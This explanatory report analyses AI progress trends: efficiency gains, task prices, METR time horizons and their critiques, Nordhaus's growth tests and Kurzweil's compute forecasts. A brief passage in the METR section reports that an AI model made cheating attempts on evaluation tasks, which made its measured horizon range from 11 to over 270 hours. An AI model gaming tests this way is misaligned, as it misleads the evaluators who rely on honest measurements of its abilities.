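*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding up its own progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept speeding up in 49 percent of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

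### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Customers notice gains in efficiency mainly as lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark scores with the prices providers charged from April 2024 to October 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On a test of hard science questions, it fell 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance and only 1.7-fold at the lowest.

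Earlier figures are often higher. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year. Many such comparisons use the price per token, but newer models often generate long reasoning before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. *The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by counting the cost of the whole test.

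None of these figures measures algorithms alone, because the price of a task has three parts:

price = operations per task × hardware cost per operation × markup

Better algorithms reduce the first factor, better chips reduce the second, and competition reduces the third. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because providers can't charge much more for these than they cost to run. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

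*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with Ho's eight-month halving time and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures are close, but they don't confirm each other. The price study covers running a model, while Ho's estimate covers training one. A developer can make a small model perform better by training it for longer, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of running a model at a given level of performance.

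The rise in chip rents in 2026 makes it harder to correct for hardware. Suppose that algorithms cut the operations per task threefold in a year while the rent of the same chips rises 20 percent. The price of a task then falls 2.5-fold. An analyst who assumed that hardware had become 1.4 times cheaper, as in a normal year, would conclude that algorithms had improved only 1.8-fold.

Lower prices have not reduced total spending. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks on new models stayed level or rose, because better models are larger and reason for longer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, where use has grown faster than computing costs have fallen.

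### When growth rates can be multiplied

Forecasters often combine these trends into one figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

By definition, growth in computing equals growth in spending times growth in computing per dollar, as long as both factors cover the same purchases in the same years and neither already includes the other. It is easy to use the wrong factor because 2.5 is also Epoch AI's figure for the growth in computing power of the chips sold each quarter. That figure already includes better chips, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count them twice. Multiplying the fivefold growth of training compute by the growth in spending would also count the same growth twice, as would multiplying the falling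 price of a task by the improvement in chips.

The algorithmic factor can be used to describe past growth if it applies to the scale at which companies trained their models. In a forecast, it also has to be independent of spending. An estimate based on ever larger models includes gains that appeared only because the models grew, and those gains would stop if budgets stopped growing. A gain measured at a fixed scale is therefore safer for a forecast that assumes constant budgets. With Gundlach's 1.6-fold annual gain and the 1.43-fold annual improvement in computing per dollar, effective compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year. If training compute instead grew fivefold a year, the same algorithmic gain would make effective compute grow eightfold.

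## Does doubling computing power double what it achieves?

Doubling the computing power behind a task usually improves the result by a small and fairly constant amount. Chess programs and weather forecasts improved steadily only because their computing power grew exponentially. In AI, the same progress can look like a straight line or an exponential, depending on the scale used to measure it. Computing's effect on the economy depends on how well it can replace labour and other inputs. US data up to the mid-2010s showed few signs that computing was speeding up economic growth.

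### Exponential computing, steady gains

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with performance in five fields. In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power came with a roughly fixed gain in performance. The table shows the gain per doubling, which is the gain per tenfold increase multiplied by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3).

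| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation in results that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | error falls by 0.33°F | 0.10°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 points | 87% |
| Oil drilling at BP | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 13 points | 85% |

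Elo points measure playing strength. For forecasts up to seven days ahead, computing explains between 73 and 94 percent of the variation.

Weather forecasting shows how much computing a modest improvement can take. From 1972 to 2017, the US weather service's computing power grew about 51 percent a year, or roughly 100 million-fold in total. Over the same period, the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

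The structure of the problems explains much of this. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking one more move ahead multiplies the computing needed by ten, so looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The leading European model's blocks shrank from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule takes nearly 13,000 times as much.

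Economists usually assume a power law, in which output is proportional to an input raised to some exponent. Thompson and colleagues also fitted this form and found exponents from 0.02 for some weather forecasts to 0.11 for oil drilling, which means that doubling computing power improves performance by 1 to 8 percent. The power law fits about as well as the logarithmic form, so it is unclear which is right, but the gain per doubling is small in both. For ordinary physical capital, such as buildings and machines, the exponent is estimated at 0.25 to 0.4.

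How much of the improvement came from computing is less certain than the table suggests. Software improved in the same years as hardware, and any software gains that rose in step with hardware are counted as hardware gains in the statistical method. Thompson and colleagues mention a test which found that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom IBM beat only with a supercomputer. The evidence that more computing helps at all is stronger, because engineers test this directly, for example by letting a forecast run past its normal time limit.

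Two of the five results are also based on little data. Only five of the protein-folding models had usable figures for computing. Of four oil companies, only BP had data the researchers could use. Its computing power rose 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that would have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points. This estimate makes sense only together with a second one, that increasing difficulty lowered the success rate by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. Computing power and difficulty both rose steadily, so their effects are hard to separate using data from one company.

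Kurzweil conceded in 2003 that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains in chess and pattern recognition, but argued that linear gains can still matter greatly. Chess supports his argument. Programs gained about 38 Elo points a year from 1957, which took them from novice level to 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached. But linear gains require computing to keep growing exponentially. If chips stopped getting cheaper and software stood still, each further 242 points would cost ten times as much as the previous 242.

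### How the scale changes the shape of progress

A steady gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning, ignoring draws, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by four. If a program's computing power doubles every year, its rating rises linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow by about 50 percent a year.

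Measures of AI progress differ in the same way. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a capabilities index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then, the highest score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Training compute was already growing rapidly before September 2024, so its growth alone does not explain the faster pace.

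METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress in hours and finds an exponential. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, so the horizon does not show how long an AI system can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It then runs each model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is

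probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. These horizons imply that b is about 0.6, so halving the length of a 12-hour task raises the model's chance of success only from 50 to 60 percent.

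METR's latest fit in that file has the horizon doubling every 129 days, or growing about sevenfold a year. If the index gains 14 points in that year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five points. Linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon can therefore describe the same models equally well. The horizon is more useful to someone who wants to hand over longer jobs, but its steeper curve does not prove that AI is improving faster than the index indicates.

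The index may soon stop rising in a straight line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's internal data to examine how much AI speeds up AI research there. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

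### How certain is METR's doubling time?

The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these results, with 95 percent intervals where METR calculated them:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
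| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. One version of GPT-4 lost 57 percent of its estimated horizon, while GPT-5 gained 55 percent. The doubling time is also shorter for each later starting year, so a single exponential does not describe the whole period well. METR had found that an exponential fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but that comparison included only models released up to March 2025.

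The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in spring 2026, with an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Few of the tasks are long enough to measure such a model, and the times for the long ones are mostly estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

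Cheating has made some results very unreliable. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating attempts as failures. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 19 months of progress at the latest pace. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

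### Objections to the time horizon

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. METR had treated the average time of successful attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in these times and accounted for failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. As with Nordhaus's price scale, an error that multiplies every figure by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. The doubling time could change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but the reanalysis could not test this.

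Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time a person needs, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

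GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so models passed through this easy stretch after 2023. This probably made the trend look steeper than the underlying progress, but it cannot explain later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later. The horizon therefore doubled about every 100 days, though the estimates for both models are very uncertain.

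Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It compares its tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

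Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons projected from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's pace. If the gap stayed constant, real work would follow the same exponential with a delay. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projection from June to October 2026, so the gap is widening. Four months is a short period, and the projected horizons may lie beyond the range METR can measure reliably. Even so, this is the more serious objection because it concerns the growth rate.

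In November 2026, METR responded to part of this criticism in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities still improved exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The best models still improved within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". These grades show progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

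### Can cheap computing speed up the whole economy?

Some computer scientists and economists expect cheap computing and AI to make economic growth accelerate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) objects that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Producing food or housing also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect of ever cheaper computing on growth therefore depends on how easily computing can replace these other inputs.

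Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other inputs, firms use σ percent more of it relative to them. A standard formula with two inputs is

Y = [a·I^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, I is information capital (computers and software, adjusted for quality), and L is all other inputs. The constant a is the share of costs that goes to information capital at the start, when I, L and Y all equal 1. Suppose this share is 10 percent, which is reasonable because Nordhaus puts US purchases of information technology at about 11 percent of GDP in 2002.

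With σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.1/I + 0.9/L). If L stays at 1, output stays below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, no matter how much computing the economy has. With σ = 2, the formula becomes Y = (0.1·√I + 0.9·√L)², and output has no upper limit as I grows. In the borderline case, σ = 1, output is I^0.1 · L^0.9.

| Information capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
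| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 3.61 |
| 1 million | 1.11 | 3.98 | about 10,200 |

The first doubling raises output by 5 to 8 percent in all three cases, so it is hard to infer the elasticity from the early effects of computing. After a millionfold increase, the outcome depends almost entirely on the elasticity. With σ = 0.5, information capital becomes so cheap that its share of costs falls almost to zero, and the scarce inputs limit production. With σ = 2, its share rises to 99 percent.

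An elasticity above 1 can also make growth accelerate, because the economy can use its output to build more information capital. Once this capital dominates, output is proportional to its quality multiplied by its quantity, K. If quality rises at a constant rate h and people invest a fixed share of output, then

dK/dt = k·e^(ht)·K

where k is a constant. Kurzweil's 2005 model has the same equation, with growing spending in place of rising quality, so growth is doubly exponential here too. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ = 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and information capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rose very fast, although labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

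### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of such an acceleration in US data using seven tests, one on consumers and six on production. In the consumer test, he checked whether the goods whose prices fall fastest take a growing share of spending, which would move overall growth towards the high growth rates of the industries that make them.

| Sign of coming acceleration | What the data show | Found? |
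|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that become cheaper | a slight shift away from them | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | average of 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| The price of capital falls ever faster relative to wages | yearly fall of 1.4% in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
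| Capital grows faster than output | slower in all three periods | No |
| Information capital takes a growing share of all capital | software up from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, computers down from 0.7% to 0.5% | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which the simulated economy reached when capital received about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. A projection based on the growth of information capital put the singularity more than a century away. Nordhaus warned that the rising capital share may have other causes, such as housing or errors in the data.

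These projections assume that the shares rise in a straight line, while the model predicts acceleration. The simulated economy also looked ordinary for decades before growth exploded, so the lack of rapid growth in 2014 is weak evidence about 2050. The tests are stronger evidence against the model where the data moved in the wrong direction. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, makes this point about four of the six production tests.

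The more basic limitation is that the elasticity can change. Nordhaus's data end before companies began to use today's AI systems. Spreadsheets and databases mostly helped office workers do their jobs, whereas AI that can do a whole job replaces labour far more directly. Nordhaus makes a similar point about a 1965 prediction. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon believed that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected no great rise in productivity growth. Nordhaus argues that if Simon was right about computers, productivity would probably accelerate greatly.

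Some economists suspect that official statistics miss much of the benefit of computing. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy 77 percent of information technology, and that measured output includes the benefits they get from it. Consumers' purchases come to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Underestimating productivity growth in these products by 10 percent a year would therefore lower the figure for the whole economy by 0.25 percent a year, about a fifth of average productivity growth. Nordhaus mistakenly gives 0.025 percent. Nordhaus makes a similar error in valuing free internet services at 135 billion dollars a year, since the stated assumptions give about 400 billion.

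The corrected figures weaken the claim that hidden gains are negligible. However, Nordhaus calls the 10 percent an upper bound, and a constant error would hide some growth but not an acceleration in growth. The tests based on shares of income and capital also depend little on how statisticians adjust prices for quality.

### The doubling time of the world economy

Hanson has argued from a much longer history that growth could accelerate suddenly. In this account, the human economy has gone through a series of periods of exponential growth, doubling roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the shift to industry by about 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

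Two transitions are a very small sample, and estimates of output before modern statistics rely heavily on guesses about population and living standards. Some researchers instead fit a single accelerating curve to the same history. In their view, a larger population produces more ideas, which allow further growth, so the doubling time shrinks gradually rather than in separate modes. That curve does not fit the slowdown in world population growth since the 1960s. Hanson's pattern makes a sudden acceleration conceivable, but it does not show that computing would cause one or when it would happen.

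The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles output in 23 years. If the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will rise more than 10,000-fold in that time. Between 1945 and 2006, computing per dollar doubled about 40 times by Nordhaus's index, while US productivity growth declined slightly. If computing had been a good substitute for other inputs throughout that period, growth should have accelerated noticeably.

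*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) found a large gain from a newer AI model, though the trial was a pilot with a single task. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

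A speedup from AI raises output less when it applies to only part of a job, just as Amdahl's law limits the benefit of adding processor cores. If a task takes up a fifth of someone's working time and AI makes it 1.8 times as fast, they get about 10 percent more done. Even if the task took no time at all, the gain would be only 25 percent. To raise output much further, AI would have to speed up the other four fifths as well.

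## How far ahead can the trend be extrapolated?

Past data support rough forecasts of computing prices for five or ten years. After that, the range of plausible outcomes becomes very wide. In one statistical model for transistors, the 95 percent range extends about a factor of 4 either side of the central forecast after five years, and a factor of 35 after twenty. In 2005, Kurzweil forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy in 2023. His figure was still about 110 times what the average AI chip provided per $1,000 at the end of 2025. Many recent forecasters have instead underestimated AI. Today's type of chip could probably become a few hundred times more energy efficient before reaching physical limits, but under the industry's plans, transistors will shrink very slowly.

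### A random walk with drift

The usual way to extrapolate Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. This treats every deviation from the line as temporary, so if a shortage makes chips expensive one year, the forecast is that prices will soon return to the line. Kurzweil takes this view of the whole economy in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, saying that output "snaps back" after a recession to where it would have been without one.

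Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. This model is a random walk with drift, so a bad year permanently raises the expected path of costs.

The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest cost plus τ times the estimated drift, and it can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and τ independent shocks have a total variance of τs². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, which gives the estimate a variance of s²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to τ and its variance to τ². Together:

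variance of the forecast error = s²·(τ + τ²/m)

When the record is long and the forecast horizon is short, most of the forecast error comes from new shocks. Error in the estimated trend contributes equally when the horizon is as long as the record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data for 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer hardware. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the preceding six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as the formula implied, mainly because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to cluster. Adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to the current one corrects for this. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the errors, the predicted error variance at long horizons nearly doubles.

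The corrected model described the spread of errors well, though at horizons beyond 11 years technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast. The test was also somewhat generous. The researchers dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because these had not improved significantly over their whole history, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

Changing the formula for the trend doesn't make forecasts much more accurate. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts based on Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, usually miss in the same direction as those based on Moore's law and by a similar amount.

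### Transistor prices 5, 10 and 20 years ahead

The transistor record covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The drift was −0.50, so the cost halved every 1.4 years, and s was 0.24. For a ten-year forecast, the simple formula multiplies s² by 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 1.68, so the actual cost should lie within a factor of e^1.68, or about 5.3, of the forecast 95 percent of the time. Correcting for runs of good and bad years raises the factor to 9.5.

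| Years ahead | Central forecast for transistors per dollar | 95% range | Average doubling time in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 3- to 53-fold | 0.9 to 3.4 years |
| 10 | 150-fold | 16- to 1,400-fold | 1.0 to 2.5 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 630- to 770,000-fold | 1.0 to 2.1 years |

The further ahead the model forecasts, the wider the range of plausible prices becomes, while the range for the average doubling time narrows because fast and slow years partly cancel out. Over twenty years, the model's estimate of the average pace is therefore fairly certain, but its highest plausible price is still 1,200 times its lowest.

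Transistors are a favourable case. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are usually less predictable. For DRAM, which improved almost as fast as transistors, s was 0.38, so a ten-year forecast for DRAM has about the same range as a twenty-year forecast for transistors.

All these ranges assume that the drift stays constant. In 2005, a forecaster could reasonably have extrapolated Nordhaus's postwar doubling time of 1.5 years to 2022 and expected 11.3 doublings of computing per dollar. By Coyle and Hampton's average for ordinary processors, there were only about 3.3. The forecast would have been about 270 times too high, which is outside the model's 95 percent range for 17 years, a factor of 24 based on the noise in transistor prices.

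The same extrapolation does much better on Kurzweil's own chart. At 1.5 years per doubling, computing per dollar should have risen about 4,100-fold from 2005 to 2023, and Kurzweil reports 11,200-fold in his later book. The two tests probably differ mostly because they use different machines. A trend in the best available computing can continue after ordinary processors fall behind, but a forecaster in 2005 would have had to leave open which kind of machine would keep up with it.

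### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix gives dated predictions, including that 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. That figure is his estimate of the computing needed to reproduce the functions of a human brain. A simulation that follows each connection between neurons would need about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. The prediction can be checked against hardware prices whether or not either estimate is right.

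According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. For 1,000 dollars, the speed in 16-bit operations was therefore

1,000 × 1.4 × 10¹² / 16 ≈ 9 × 10¹³ per second

That is about 110 times lower than the forecast, more than two years after the target date. By then Kurzweil's curve had risen to about 10¹⁷, more than 1,000 times the actual figure.

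A factor of 110 is 6.8 doublings. At one doubling every 1.7 years, 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2037, fourteen years later than forecast. Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, gives dates from about 2035 to 2042. Even this range is too narrow, because the estimate is based on less than three years of sales. Under the random-walk formula, a ten-year forecast based on three years of data has more than three times the variance of one based on 37 years.

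The size of the miss depends on several choices:

- Kurzweil did not define how many bits a calculation involves. Counting 8-bit operations halves the gap to about 57-fold.
- If the forecast meant 2005 dollars, 1,000 of them are worth about 1,640 at 2.5 percent annual inflation. With 16-bit operations, the gap is then about 70-fold.
- Google's TPU v6e offered 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, which reduces the gap to 44-fold. But that is at Google's own cost price.

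Even with all three choices made in Kurzweil's favour, the forecast was about 13 times too high, and computing would reach the forecast level around 2032. Other choices make the gap larger. The prices cover only the chip and its module, whereas most of Kurzweil's earlier data points were complete computers, and the speeds are theoretical peaks.

Kurzweil's forecast of the pace was wrong too. The acceleration he described implies a doubling time of nine to ten and a half months by 2026, so a dollar should buy at least 2.2 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Epoch AI estimates 1.49 times, with an upper bound of 1.66.

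Most of the error came from assuming that growth would accelerate. From 2005 to 2023, the fitted curve rises about 220,000-fold, 20 times the gain Kurzweil later reported. The steady 1.5-year doubling time gives a figure within a factor of three of the reported gain.

### Industry roadmaps

Engineers with detailed plans can also miss a break in the trend. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that Kurzweil took his clock-speed projection from the 2002 edition of the chip industry's joint technology roadmap. The projection failed within about two years, when clock speeds levelled off.

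In roadmaps of that period, the same community of experts that overestimated clock speeds was too pessimistic about leakage current. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, recall a projection that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the late 2000s. It didn't, and in the 2010s manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors with a raised channel that leaks far less.

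Experts in other industries have done no better. Farmer and Lafond cite several decades of forecasts that put US nuclear power costs at roughly a third of their actual level. They recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts, whose typical errors are known.

### Why recent forecasts of AI were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. The public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions. AI experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

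| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
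| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, Todd misjudged how progress on a logarithmic scale shows up in test scores. Going from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a score can rise very quickly once it is no longer tiny.

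Forecasters' record is more mixed than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far, and that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*.

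Todd's misses are also not independent, because benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose in the same boom. They are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias toward low forecasts than the same number of misses in unrelated fields would be.

Kurzweil's overestimate and these underestimates are compatible because they concern different quantities. Kurzweil forecast how much computing power a fixed sum of money would buy. AI capability also depends on how much companies spend and how efficiently they use the hardware, and both have grown very quickly. At the end of 2025, 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second cost about 114,000 dollars instead of the 1,000 Kurzweil forecast. That is too much for a home computer, but an AI company that spent a billion dollars on chips could buy almost 9,000 times as much computing power.

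The compatibility may not last, because spending can't keep multiplying at its recent rate for much more than a few years. Forecasts of AI for the 2030s therefore depend more heavily on the hardware trend that Kurzweil overestimated, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

### The energy needed for a calculation

Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing information. Erasing a bit means that two possible states, 0 and 1, become one. The memory loses entropy, and its surroundings must gain at least as much in the form of heat:

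E = k_B·T·ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value without the factor ln 2. The difference is small beside the other uncertainties in their estimate.)

*Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) puts the energy of one switch in an ordinary chip at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is roughly 3,500 times the Landauer limit, or nearly 12 doublings away. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated that processors would reach the limit in less than 18 years if their efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. But that rate was for the whole period from 1946 to 2009. At Koomey's later figure of 2.6 years per doubling, closing the same gap would take about 30 years.

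Practical chips will run into other limits long before they reach Landauer's. A transistor that held its state with the minimum energy would constantly flip by accident, so reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. One operation also requires many switches, and chips spend much of their energy charging the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues combine these costs for one 4-bit operation:

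E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy of one switch and N is the number of transistors that switch, with one wire for each. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L its average length, and V the voltage. N could be between 30 and 3,000. The low figure is for a bare multiplication circuit in which only a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, and the high figure includes the control circuits that real processors need. The lowest voltage considered practical is 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

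The researchers drew values for all these quantities at random from their plausible ranges and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they put at about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. One standard deviation either way covers gains from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. At 2.6 years per doubling, a 200-fold gain would take 20 years from the H100's release in 2022. The 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's fastest chips doubled every 1.57 years, and at that pace the same gain would take 12 years.

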